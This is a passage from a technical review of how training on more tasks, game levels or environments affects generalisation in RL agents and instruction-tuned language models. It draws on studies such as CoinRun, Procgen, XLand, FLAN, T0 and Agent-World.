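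Letting the model reason in writing before each action had a larger effect in some cases. After ALFWorld training, the model scored 30.5% in WebShop with written reasoning and 1.0% without it. The model did not need reasoning to succeed in the environment it was trained in. Training in Sokoban raised its score there by 35.7 points with reasoning and 60.7 without, which suggests that the model can learn quick reactions that work well in one environment and fail in others. But models trained in WebShop or SciWorld did slightly better at Sokoban without reasoning. Liu and colleagues switched reasoning off for both training and testing, so some of the losses may come from having to act in an unfamiliar environment without reasoning, regardless of how the model was trained.

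An initial stage of imitation, using demonstrations from a few environments, can protect the skills they cover but leave others more exposed. Liu and colleagues, who compare this stage to mid-training (a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning), tested a model that had been through it against one that had received only a short period of reinforcement learning in WebShop. After Sokoban training, the WebShop score fell from 34.4% to 15.0% in the model without imitation, but only from 38.3% to 34.0% in the model with it. Sokoban was not in the demonstrations, and its scores showed the opposite pattern. After WebShop training, the Sokoban score stayed about the same in the model without imitation and fell from 14.1% to 9.0% in the model with it.

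Differences between the starting models may also explain why Liu and colleagues found losses while Xi and colleagues found small gains. Both Meta models had recently been trained in some of the test environments and could lose the skills they had learned there. The Qwen models had not, so almost any improvement in how they handled long tasks could raise their scores. Neither study found large positive transfer from a single environment.

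### Learning to search in a fictional world

In *PhantomEnvironments*, Kabra, Selvam and colleagues (2026) obtained much larger gains outside the training environment. They generated a fictional world of 1,000 people from rules, with a short article about each. An agent had to search the articles to answer questions that chained together up to seven relationships, such as "Who is the friend of Alice's parent?" No person or language model wrote the tasks, and a program worked out every correct answer.

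After training on about 55,000 questions, four small models improved on all six outside tests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score rose from 25.5 to 48.4, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's from 9.5 to 35.1. The scores, out of 100, measure how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one. The training could not have taught the models the facts they needed, so they must have become better at finding them.

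The tests were close to the training in other respects. Each gave the agent the same instructions and the same two actions, searching and answering, and required it to combine facts from several documents. Only the documents and the wording of the questions were new. One of the six tests was itself set in a fictional world. The result shows that an agent can apply a search method to new material, much as Xi and colleagues saw between SearchQA and WebShop, but not that it could use an unfamiliar tool. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the scores of all four models changed by no more than 0.2 points.

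Kabra and colleagues also trained the models on the same number of real questions, answered from Wikipedia. In one matched pair of runs, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 65.6 on three older Wikipedia tests after real training and 58.1 after fictional training. On the three newer tests, it averaged 35.9 after real training and 39.0 after fictional training, but the two were almost equal when the fictional test was excluded. The Llama and Phi models did somewhat better with real questions even on the newer tests. A generated world is therefore a cheap substitute for real search data that is sometimes nearly as good, but not clearly better.

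The form of the questions mattered more than their apparent complexity. Kabra and colleagues found that transfer got worse when they added conditions to some questions, such as a person's hobby or date of birth. A rare detail often led straight to the right article, so agents learned to search for the entire question. One agent trained on these questions had to name the song that Paul McCartney wrote for the performer of "Valotte". It searched six times for nearly the same sentence and gave the wrong song. An agent trained on plain chains of relationships first looked for the performer, Julian Lennon, and then found "Hey Jude". An environment can reward a habit that works well inside it but harms performance elsewhere, even when every grade is correct.

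### From office work to software engineering

Surge AI, which sells training environments, has reported some of the most distant positive transfer. In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion weights, on 1,000 customer-support tasks at a simulated seller of computer parts. The model gained 11.39 points on new tasks at the same simulated company and less on two closely related tests, one of function calls and one of retail customer service.

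A third test, Toolathlon, has 108 long tasks, including managing servers and grading students' assignments, across 32 applications. The model's success rate rose from 18.8% to 25.6%, and the number of tasks it solved in all three runs rose from 10 to 19. The subjects differ from customer support, but the agent still works by calling software tools.

The retail gain of 7.4 points gives a transfer ratio of 0.65 and the Toolathlon gain a ratio of 0.60, far above the 0.08 from the five smaller environments. The ratios differ mostly because gains in the training environment averaged 41 points in the earlier study and were 11 here. Gains outside the training environment were fairly similar, at 2 to 7 points here and 3 to 7 points for four of the five environments that Xi and colleagues tested. GLM 4.6 could already use tools well, so it had less to learn about the mechanics of its environment,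 and more of its progress may have come from general habits such as checking every condition before acting.

Mehta and colleagues credit the quality, diversity and realism of the simulated company for the transfer. This is a guess, because they did not train on a simpler or less realistic version for comparison. The Sokoban results also give some reason to doubt that realism helped.

A second Surge AI experiment included a harder test of how far training transfers. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 tasks involving spreadsheets, documents, calendars, web browsers and terminals, none of which were software engineering tasks.

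| Test | Relation to the training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 new office tasks | Same collection | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Toolathlon | New tasks, some of the same tools | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | Different tasks, also solved with tools | 54.8% | 60.1% |
| BFCL-V4 (function calls) | Mostly shorter exercises in using tools | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (fixing code repositories) | Different field | 20.5% | 26.3% |
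| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) | Training included some terminal use | 44.9% | 47.7% |

The gain on SWE-Bench Pro gives a transfer ratio of 0.33. In a comparison of 731 pairs of attempts, the trained model ran a formal test in 73% of its attempts, up from 38%, and added an average of 112 lines of code, down from 416. It also repeated lookups less often. These changes may explain the gain, since careful checking and small, targeted edits are useful in both spreadsheets and code repositories.

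This experiment does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The starting model failed most of the tasks, so the researchers first trained it to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by a stronger model, Kimi K2.6. The starting model may have picked up its careful habits during this stage. The researchers did not test the two stages separately, and they ran the full training only once. The training also covered 27 categories of work, which makes it much broader than training in a single shop or grid world. The held-in figure of 27.5% is imprecise because it represents 11 successes in 40 tasks, up from four.

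### Rearranging the tasks

Transfer can also depend on how training tasks are connected, even when the kind of task stays the same. *No Reset* (2026) compares training a 30-billion-parameter model on separate tasks with training it on sequences of tasks in a continuing session. The test, MemoryArena, covers four domains absent from training, in which later work depends on what the agent learned earlier. The model's success rate on the physics problems was 35% before either kind of training, 25% after training on separate tasks, and 55% after training on sequences.

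In *CrossEnv*, Yu, Lan and colleagues (2026) link environments so that an agent must use a flight's arrival time from one service to book a restaurant through another. They report some transfer to new combinations of services and to longer tasks. A developer with a limited number of environments may therefore get more transfer by connecting them than by training on each one separately.

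## How many game levels earlier agents needed to generalise

Between 2018 and 2023, several teams studied a simpler version of the same problem by training small neural networks to play computer games whose levels a program could generate without limit. The networks started with random weights and had never read any text. Researchers could easily vary the number of training levels from one to hundreds of thousands, so they were able to make some of the first measurements of how performance on new material grows with the amount of training material.

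Producing levels this way is called procedural generation. Each level comes from a seed, a number that fixes the program's random choices, so the same seed always gives the same level. Researchers train an agent on a limited set of seeds and test it on others from the same generator. The difference is the generalisation gap:

generalisation gap = average score on training levels − average score on new levels

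If the gap is zero, the agent plays new levels as well as the ones it practised. A large gap means it has overfitted, or learned things that work only on its training levels. A new level usually changes a game's layout but not its rules, so it is a new task in the same environment. Most of these experiments therefore measured how many tasks an agent needs before it has much held-in gain.

### From five starting positions to 128,000 mazes

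Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, began with simple physics simulations. In one, called Thrower, an arm throws a ball at a box whose position depends on the seed. On new seeds, an agent trained on one seed scored −101, an agent trained on five scored −53 and an agent trained on 100 scored −50 (higher is better), so five seeds were nearly enough. But when the researchers put five boxes in random places and told the agent which one to hit, even training on 100 seeds left a gap between its scores on training seeds and new ones. In another test, the agent uncovered a hidden picture of a handwritten digit piece by piece and had to name the digit, and a gap remained even after training on 10,000 pictures.

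Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built CoinRun, a game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin at the far end of the level. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one agent on about 2 million levels that almost never repeated. Every agent played for the same number of steps, so an agent with only 100 levels must have played each one thousands of times. The table shows the percentage of levels solved by two kinds of network, averaged over five runs.

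| Training levels | Three-layer network, training levels | Three-layer network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
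| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both networks solved nearly every level they had practised but only two-thirds of new ones. The deeper network needed 8,000 training levels to bring its success rates on practised and new levels within one percentage point of each other. Most of the improvement came by 4,000 levels. Its failure rate on new levels fell from 20% with 500 training levels to 4% with 4,000, then only to 2% with 16,000.

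Harder games needed more levels. In a maze game where the agent could see only the squares around it, an agent trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of those and 87% of new ones, and the gap between training and new mazes closed only at 128,000. In a version of CoinRun with coins scattered across platforms, the gap had almost closed at 6,400 levels, with average scores of 11.7 on training levels and 11.4 on new ones. Adding levels still helped after that, raising the score on new levels to 15.2 at 409,600 levels. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this improvement to the mix of easy and hard levels, which acts as a curriculum. An agent trained on more levels is more likely to learn skills that carry over between levels, and these skills also raise its score on the training levels.

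Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the test to Procgen, a collection of 16 games with procedurally generated levels. In almost every game, agents overfitted strongly to small training sets, and they needed as many as 10,000 levels to perform as well on new levels as on the training levels. In a separate experiment, agents always met the levels in the same order, as in many video games. They became competent at the first several levels, but their scores collapsed when the order was randomised, which showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game as a whole.

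The researchers trained a separate agent for each of the 16 games. Procgen therefore shows how many levels an agent needs to learn one game, but not whether learning that game helps with the other 15.

### Getting more from the same levels

The deeper CoinRun network needed only 1,000 training levels to solve about 84% of new ones, while the three-layer network needed 8,000. A better network can therefore learn from far fewer levels, but only if they offer some variety. When trained on 100 levels, the two networks did equally well on new ones. Training on 4,000 levels instead raised the three-layer network's score by 12 points and the deeper network's by 29.

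Procgen showed a similar benefit from larger networks. The largest network tested, which had about 16 times as many weights as the smallest of the same design, learned faster and did better on new levels after training on 500 levels. An older, simpler network hardly learned to play at all.

Cobbe and colleagues also tried regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. Using 500 CoinRun levels, they penalised large weights, switched off random parts of the network during training, or covered parts of the picture with coloured rectangles. Each technique improved performance on new levels, but combining several was only slightly better than using one. Making the agent's behaviour more random worked better than any of these techniques, whether they replaced some of its actions with random ones or rewarded it for varying its choices.

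### Why a limited set of levels leaves an agent uncertain

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, explain part of the problem with an imaginary robot that feeds otters in a zoo. The robot can find the otters by looking through the window of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time, or by reading a map. After enough practice it reads the maps of its training zoos perfectly, so it learns to use them instead of looking. If it reads fewer than 95% of the maps of new zoos correctly, it would do better to look through the windows, but it has learned not to because the map worked better in every training zoo.

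More generally, a limited set of training levels is consistent with many possible worlds, and the agent cannot know which of them it will face. Let D stand for what the agent could learn from its training levels, M for a possible world and π for the agent's policy. If the agent's initial assumptions about the possible worlds are right, its expected score in new conditions is

expected score = E[score of π in M], averaged over M ~ P(M | D)

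A policy's expected score is the average of its scores in all the possible worlds, weighted by how likely each world is given the training levels. A policy that does well on this average allows for several possible worlds and tries something else when one approach fails. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the best policy on the training levels, where an agent that has practised enough has no uncertainty left.

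The researchers demonstrated this with pictures of clothing. An agent guesses what a picture shows until it is right, and loses one point for each wrong guess. Suppose it gives a 60% chance to a coat, 30% to a shirt and 10% to a dress. If it tries them in that order, it loses 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 points on average. If it always answers "coat" and the episode ends after 20 guesses, it loses 0.4 × 20 = 8 points on average. An agent trained with a standard method kept repeating its first wrong answer in this way. Its first guess was right on the training pictures, so it never had to learn what to do after a mistake.

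Kabra and colleagues' search agent made a similar error when it kept repeating nearly the same query. Nobody has shown that the cause was the same, and a language model at least has its failed attempts in its context. It still has to learn to use them, which is more likely if its first approach often fails during training.

Ghosh and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by training four policies on different samples of the training levels and penalising them for disagreeing. They then combined the policies in a way that kept open any action that at least one of them favoured. With 200 training levels, the combined agent beat the standard method on new levels in three of four Procgen games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 training mazes, the standard agent, unlike the combined one, got worse at new mazes as training continued and finished below its random starting policy. Some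 of the poor generalisation from having few levels therefore comes from the training method, and a developer can reduce it without making more levels.

### Randomising a simulator for robots

Robotics researchers face this uncertainty whenever they train in a simulator, because they know the friction and lighting of the real world only roughly. In domain randomisation, they change such settings from one training episode to the next, so a robot can score consistently high only by behaving in ways that work across many settings. If the real world falls within the range they chose, the robot can treat it as one more variation. The coloured rectangles in CoinRun and the irrelevant details that Liu and colleagues later added to language agents' environments were simple forms of the same idea.

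The uncertainty argument suggests that this works because random settings prevent the agent from relying on exact knowledge of its world, which pushes it towards methods that tolerate mistakes. But Ghosh and colleagues warn that randomness added without regard to what the agent is unsure about can fail badly. An agent may need to act decisively in a familiar maze and explore at random in an unfamiliar one, and it does not learn that difference from the same amount of noise everywhere.

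Varying one feature may also do little to prepare an agent for changes in another. In Thrower, where the seed sets the target's position, training on 100 seeds instead of one raised the score on new seeds from −99 to −50. When Zhang and colleagues added random noise to the agent's observations during the test, its score fell to −94, which removed nearly all the benefit. Developers who rely on randomisation therefore have to guess which features will differ in use, much as developers of environments have to guess which skills customers will need.

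### Many games in one world

DeepMind moved from testing agents on new levels to testing them on new games. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) introduced XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world in which a program generates the landscape, the objects and each player's goal. A goal combines simple conditions, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one, and the agent reads it at the start. Controls and physics stay the same in every game. The agent trained on 700,000 games, and the researchers excluded from training any games and landscapes too similar to those in the main test.

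The final agent earned some reward in every test task that a person could have solved, but this is a weak standard because satisfying the goal for a single moment was enough. Its median score was 112% of a reference score set by the best mixture of agents the team had already trained. It therefore did better than its predecessors, but this is not a comparison with people.

A set of 42 hand-written tasks gives a better idea of how well the agent generalised. They included hide and seek and capture the flag, neither of which had appeared in training. The agent satisfied its goals for an average of 585 of the 900 steps in each task, or 65% of the theoretical maximum. In one task it had to reach an object on a high floor with no ramp. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, then froze the slab in place and walked up it. That may have been luck as much as planning, and the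 agent failed when a task required several ramps. It also fell into inescapable pits, which had never existed in training, and failed to lead another player to a target even though that player was programmed to follow it.

Broad training still gave the agent a large head start on tasks it found hard. Stooke and colleagues picked a number of the handwritten tasks and gave the agent about 30 minutes of further training on each:

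| Agent | Average score, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| New agent after 30 minutes of training | 9% |
| XLand agent with no further training | 39% |
| XLand agent after 30 more minutes | 77% |

With further training, the agent learned to lead the other player to the target. This kind of transfer is useful to developers, but tests that allow no further training don't detect it. After broad practice, an agent can need much less training to learn each additional environment, even if it still needs some.

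The choice of games mattered as well as their number. Many randomly generated games were too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything, so during training a filter kept only tasks that the agent did not yet do well but could do better than a player acting at random. Without this filter, the score the agent matched or beat on 90% of test games fell by about 65%.

### Learning the rules during play

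*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) added hidden rules to XLand. For example, bringing two objects together might replace them with a third. The agent, AdA, played each task several times in a row and remembered its earlier attempts, so it could find out which world it was in, the strategy that the uncertainty argument supports. Its score improved with more attempts on more than 80% of new tasks from the same generator, with no change to its weights.

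Bauer and colleagues also compared a pool of 200 million training tasks with one of 25 billion. Training on the larger pool led to higher scores on new tasks, and the larger of two models benefited more. The researchers conclude that large models are especially prone to overfitting a small pool. The CoinRun results suggest a more favourable interpretation, that stronger models benefit more from extra tasks. In CoinRun too, the stronger network gained more from extra levels, and it did at least as well as the weaker one on new levels.

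Both pool sizes are less impressive than they sound. The 25 billion tasks come from pairing 50,000 landscapes with 500,000 games. The main AdA agent trained for 100 billion steps, and even the shortest attempt at a task takes 75 steps, so it trained on at most about 5% of that pool. The content of the tasks also limited what the agent could learn. When the researchers compared two equally large sets of tasks, making the model bigger helped less if the tasks were simple.

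AdA and a group of human players then tried 30 tasks written by hand. Both improved with practice, and AdA's median score rose at least as steeply as theirs, although the players complained of lag. People could solve a few tasks that AdA could not. One required using an object as a tool to move another object, which almost never comes up in XLand, even across billions of tasks. Showing the agent a human demonstration helped on some tasks but could not make up for skills missing from its training.

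### Generated worlds since 2024

Later work tested more directly whether learning one game helps with another. In *Massively Multiagent Minigames for Training Generalist Agents*, Choe, Sullivan and Suárez (2024) built several games from the parts of one large simulation in which up to 128 agents gather food, fight and trade. They compared specialists, each trained on one game, with a generalist trained on several. After the same amount of practice at a given game, the generalist matched or beat the specialist, so the extra games did no harm and often helped. But the generalist had also practised the other games, so this does not show that mixed training needs less practice overall.

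The same project had 1,298 training tasks and 63 test tasks intended to measure generalisation to new goals, maps and opponents. The best agent completed less than 16% of the test. Too few training tasks may be one reason for the low score, but the agents also trained on a single desktop computer and faced opponents that were improving too.

By 2025 and 2026, researchers were using generated worlds to train language models. Kabra and colleagues' fictional population and Sun, Cao and colleagues' factory puzzles follow the same approach as CoinRun, except that the model starts with a great deal of knowledge. Fewer than a thousand factory puzzles were enough for a model to master one family of them. Puzzles and platform games are too different for a fair comparison, but the model surely needed so few partly because it already knew how programs work, while a CoinRun agent had to learn what a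 ledge was from pixels.

The thousands of levels that CoinRun and Procgen required are therefore a poor guide to how many tasks a language model needs, and a worse guide to how many environments it needs, because both benchmarks mostly tested agents on new levels of a familiar game. Meulemans, Lindner and Dorner's *Proposal*, a plan for studying how generalisation scales, gives another reason for caution about XLand. Language models learn from text in the same languages that people later use with them, whereas XLand is far from any practical job. Extrapolating from XLand would require knowing how the resources needed to generalise grow with the complexity of the problem as well as with the amount of training.

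Some of the patterns are more likely than the numbers to apply to language models. A model trained repeatedly on a small set of tasks can keep improving on them while learning little of general use, so developers need to test it on tasks held back from training. Stronger models may also gain more from added variety, which would make new environments more valuable as models improve. A reader commenting on the proposal by Meulemans and colleagues pointed out that this work still lacks a measurement of how many more examples would make up for a given loss of diversity in the problems. The CoinRun and Procgen experiments can't provide it, because they varied the number of levels within each game and never the number of games an agent learned.

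## How the number of training tasks affects instruction-following models

In 2021 and 2022, researchers measured more directly how the number of different training tasks affects generalisation in language models. They used instruction tuning, which trains a pretrained model to imitate correct answers to many kinds of task, each phrased as an instruction. They then tested the model on kinds of task they had left out. Scores on these tasks rose as the number of training tasks grew, and this result is the main precedent for the hope that training on enough environments will give a model general ability.

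In this research, a "task" is a type of job, such as translating French or judging whether a film review is positive. Each task has hundreds or thousands of examples, and the model writes one reply to each without interacting with an environment.

### From 62 datasets to 1,836 tasks

Wei, Bosma and colleagues introduced the method in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), using FLAN, a Google model with 137 billion weights. They sorted 62 existing datasets into 12 clusters by type of task and wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset. To test FLAN on a cluster, they trained a copy without any of that cluster's data. In a separate experiment, they set aside three clusters for testing and trained on one to seven of the others, adding the clusters with the most datasets first. The average score on the three test clusters rose with every addition except sentiment analysis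 and had not levelled off at seven.

*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) compared versions of T0, a model with 11 billion weights, trained on 39, 49 and 55 datasets. The median score rose with each increase on all five test datasets. Three closely spaced points are weak evidence of how scores depend on the number of training datasets, especially since the added datasets came from established benchmarks rather than a random sample.

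Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) tested larger numbers of training tasks in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, a collection of 1,616 tasks of 76 types. They trained Google's T5 models on up to 757 English tasks and tested them on 119 tasks of other types. Scores rose log-linearly, with each doubling of the number of training tasks adding about the same number of points, and the trend still held at 757 tasks.

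Google then trained Flan-PaLM, with 540 billion weights, on 1,836 tasks drawn from 473 datasets. It outperformed the untuned model by 9.4% on average, according to the survey *Large Language Models* (2024). In *The Flan Collection* (2023), Longpre, Hou and colleagues trained T5 models of five sizes on random subsets of the same tasks, from eight tasks up to the full set. Scores on the knowledge test MMLU again rose log-linearly with the number of tasks, and every model except the smallest did best with all of them. Scores on tasks included in the training peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined, though larger models peaked later and declined less.

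In *OPT-IML*, Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022) found no such decline when they trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 16 to 1,024 tasks. As the number of tasks grew, performance improved on unseen tasks and stayed level on trained ones. Increasing the number of task categories from four to 93 improved performance on unseen tasks when the prompt contained only an instruction, but tended to reduce it when the prompt also contained five worked examples. The first four categories already held 673 tasks, which left little room for additional categories to help.

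Transfer was stronger than in the agent experiments. On the unseen tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions, an untuned T5 model with 11 billion weights scored 30.2 on a 100-point measure of how closely an answer's wording matches the reference. Instruction tuning on other tasks raised the score to 62.0, and training directly on the test tasks raised it to 74.3. Training on other tasks therefore produced 72% of the gain from direct training, whereas the agents that Xi and colleagues trained had an average transfer ratio of 0.08. But copying the answer from an example in the prompt scored 28.5, so the untuned model was hardly attempting the tasks. Much of its improvement may have come from learning to follow instructions.

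### What mattered more than the count

More than 1,500 of Flan-PaLM's 1,836 tasks came from Super-NaturalInstructions. When Longpre and colleagues removed it from an equally weighted mixture, the MMLU score of a 3-billion-parameter model fell only from 47.3 to 46.8. Removing T0-SF, one of several much smaller sources, lowered the score to 44.7. Training on Super-NaturalInstructions alone gave 35.6, compared with 41.4 for the 62 datasets of the original FLAN. The collections define a task differently, and Super-NaturalInstructions uses an unusual format that may have limited its value. Even so, the number of tasks is clearly a poor measure of how useful a collection is for training.

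This also makes the log-linear curve harder to interpret. A random subset of 100 tasks would contain only about 15 from the smaller sources, while the full collection has around 280. The larger subsets therefore had more varied sources as well as more tasks, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

Researchers could add variety without collecting new data. One technique, input inversion, reverses a task so that the model is given an answer and has to write the question. Removing the inverted tasks from the full recipe lowered the MMLU score from 50.3 to 41.7 but did not change the average score on trained tasks, so testing only on trained tasks would have missed the benefit of inversion.

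Adding more examples of each task helped much less. Wang and colleagues found that performance stopped improving at 64 examples per task, and they warn that using more may cause a model to overfit. Varying the wording of the instructions was more useful. Sanh and colleagues found that raising the average number of prompts per dataset from one to 5.7 improved the median score on eight of 11 test datasets.

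The benefit of instruction tuning also depends on model size, but studies disagree about how. FLAN's training helped models with 68 and 137 billion weights but made models with 8 billion or fewer worse at unseen tasks. Wei and colleagues suggest that the training tasks used up the small models' capacity. Yet T0's training helped a model with only 3 billion weights. Sanh and colleagues attribute this to a different form of pretraining and more varied prompts. In *ZeroPrompt*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained on 1,000 tasks and concluded that size matters less when there are very many tasks. Wang and colleagues found large gains from size even with 757 tasks, although training on more tasks can partly make up for a model's smaller size. T5-large scored 48.0 after training on 757 tasks, about the same as the larger T5-3B after 128.

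The style of the instructions could matter more than all of this. T0 scored only 32.3 on Super-NaturalInstructions, barely above the untuned T5 model and 30 points below a model of the same size trained on that collection. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because T0 was trained on a very different style of prompt. If so, training on dozens of datasets taught T0 to handle new tasks mostly when they were phrased in a familiar way.

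### The cost of each further point

The results for T5-3B show what a log-linear curve means for a budget. The model scored 48.4 after training on 128 tasks and 54.3 in the standard set-up, which presumably used all 757. If the curve between them is

score = a + b × log₂(number of tasks)

then

b = (54.3 − 48.4) / log₂(757 / 128) = 5.9 / 2.56 = 2.3 points per doubling

Each additional point requires 1.35 times as many tasks (2^(1/2.3)). The first two rows below use the reported scores, and the last two extrapolate the trend.

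| Score | Tasks needed | Extra tasks for the next point |
|---|---|---|
| 48.4 | 128 | 45 |
| 54.3 | 757 | 266 |
| 59.3 | 3,400 | 1,200 |
| 64.3 | 15,400 | 5,400 |

At a constant price per task, each point costs 35% more than the one before. Halving the price doubles the number of tasks a developer can buy with the same money, but adds only 2.3 points. Other improvements, such as using a larger model, can be much cheaper. The 11-billion-weight model scored 62.0 with the same 757 tasks, and on this line the smaller model would need about 7,700 tasks to match it.

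Two data points can't show that the line is straight, and it must eventually flatten because no score can rise above 100. The extrapolation also holds only if new tasks are as varied as the old ones. If a developer runs out of new kinds of task and starts adding near-copies, each additional point of score will take even more tasks.

### Thresholds in controlled experiments

A smooth average over many tasks can hide a sharper change in how a model solves them. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) looked for such a change in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They trained small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, from scratch on a problem simple enough to analyse exactly. Each task has a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The network sees up to 16 examples, each with an input x and a result y = w·x + noise,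 and predicts the result for each input from the examples before it. They drew a fixed number of hidden lists and used only those in training.

A network can solve this problem in two ways. It can memorise the training lists and average them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples:

ŵ = Σ pᵢwᵢ, where pᵢ ∝ exp(−squared error of wᵢ on the examples / 2σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise. Or it can work out the list from the examples alone, using a standard method called ridge regression:

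ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

X and y contain the inputs and results seen so far, and I is the identity matrix. Memorising gives the best possible score on the training tasks but fails on new ones, for which ridge regression is the best method.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like the memoriser. With more, it moved towards the general method, and by about 32,000 tasks it solved new problems almost as well as ridge regression. Above a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, training on more examples of the same tasks made the network better at new ones, whereas below it the extra examples eventually pushed the network back towards memorising.

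The threshold roughly doubled when the hidden list doubled in length, although the number of possible lists grows exponentially with length. The network therefore did not need to cover all the possible lists to find the general method. A smaller network had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, perhaps because it could memorise less. But in CoinRun the deeper network needed fewer levels, so it is unclear whether larger models need more or less variety.

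Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, found a much lower threshold for following simple rules. They trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch to replace one string of letters with another. For example, the rule "iss → art" turns "mississippi" into "martissippi". Every training set had a million examples, but the number of rules varied. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones, even though they saw thousands of examples of each training rule, while models trained on 1,000 or more always did. The change came abruptly at around 400 rules.

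The rules also had to be of different kinds. Zhang and colleagues trained models on rules whose strings followed one of three patterns: repeated letters (aaabbbccc), repeated sequences (abcabc) or mirror images. Models trained on only one pattern could apply new rules of the same kind but scored zero on less restricted rules. Combining the first two patterns did not help. Models trained on all three could apply unrestricted rules if they had trained on more than 500 rules.

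More varied inputs reduced the number of rules a model needed. In one test, the string to be replaced could appear up to 20 times in the input. With 500 training rules, models trained on inputs where the string always appeared the same number of times scored between 0% and 7%, while a model trained on a mixture of frequencies scored 62%. The number of rules needed therefore depends on the training data, and it also differs by a factor of at least 40 between the two toy problems.

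Later that year, in *Only-IF* (2024), the same researchers moved to a pretrained model, Mistral-7B, and trained it to apply rules of algebra. With 50,000 examples in total, training on more distinct rules improved its performance on unseen rules. They also tried training it to specialize in one group of rules. Adding some rules from outside the group helped it with harder problems inside the group, but adding too many left too little practice on the group itself. A developer who wants only a coding agent may therefore benefit from training it on some other tasks too.

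Two more recent results described earlier suggest that variety also matters within one subject. Imitating more varied solutions better prepared an OLMo model for unfamiliar mathematics, and training on GURU's table questions seemed to help mainly on the datasets used in training.

### How far the precedent applies to reinforcement learning

Instruction tuning may have worked so well because it mostly brought out abilities that the models already had. FLAN's tuning took less than 2% as many steps as its pretraining, and OPT-IML's used only 0.6% as much text as its pretraining. Sixty-four examples are far too few to teach a language or a body of facts, but they may be enough to show a model which of its skills to use. FLAN also gained little on tasks that resembled pretraining. It beat its untuned version on only three of seven tests of common sense and pronoun resolution, many of which involve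 finishing a sentence. T0's median score on one sentence-completion test, HellaSwag, rose from 33.65% to 57.93% when Sanh and colleagues removed the instructions from the prompt.

The toy experiments are evidence that variety can do more than bring out existing abilities. Those networks started with random weights and so had no earlier abilities, yet they learned a general method once the tasks were varied enough. However, one short procedure solves every regression problem, and another solves every string replacement. Tasks like filing expenses and repairing a server may share habits such as checking the result, but they are unlikely to share a complete method.

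If reinforcement learning also mainly makes existing skills more reliable, as Yue and colleagues argue, then training across many kinds of work could improve a model on kinds it never practised, as with instruction tuning. But pretraining text contains many translations and summaries, and probably far fewer complete records of someone closing a company's accounts in the company's software. A model would therefore have less existing skill at that work for training to bring out, and it would produce fewer successes to reward.

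The tests were also easier than what an agent faces in an unfamiliar environment. FLAN's unseen tasks had new goals, but the model still read a passage and wrote a reply, while an agent also has to learn which commands work and what they do. T0 lost most of its advantage when only the style of the instructions changed, so the instruction-tuning curves probably overstate how quickly agents would improve in new environments.

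Reinforcement learning environments also take much more work to build than instruction-tuning datasets did. FLAN reused public datasets that already contained the answers. For T0, 36 volunteers wrote prompts, and students contributed some of the tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions as coursework. An environment needs working software, realistic data and a grader that a model cannot easily fool. Instruction tuning went from FLAN's 62 datasets to Flan-PaLM's 473 in about a year, nearly three doublings. Barnett and colleagues hope for a comparable jump from reinforcement learning, but developers would have to build most of the material for each doubling themselves.

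## How results change as language-model agents train in more environments

In instruction tuning, scores on unfamiliar tasks can keep rising as the number of training tasks grows. Since late 2025, several teams have looked for the same pattern in reinforcement learning by training copies of a model on small and large collections of environments. Most found that larger collections help, though one found that scores eventually fall. Why they help is harder to establish. A model may learn general skills from the variety, or a larger collection may be more likely to contain something close to the test.

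### From zero to 1,978 environments

*Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a project of Renmin University of China and ByteDance, has the longest curve of results against number of training environments. The team built 1,978 environments, each a database with a set of software tools for reading and changing it. Language models did most of the building. Given a theme, such as the specification of a real online service, one agent gathered data from the web into a database, and another wrote the tools and tests for them. The team kept a tool if its code ran and it passed more than half of its tests. They kept a task if an agent succeeded in at least two of five attempts.

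They then compared models trained on 0, 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and all 1,978 environments. The table shows the results for 0 and 1,978 environments on their four tests.

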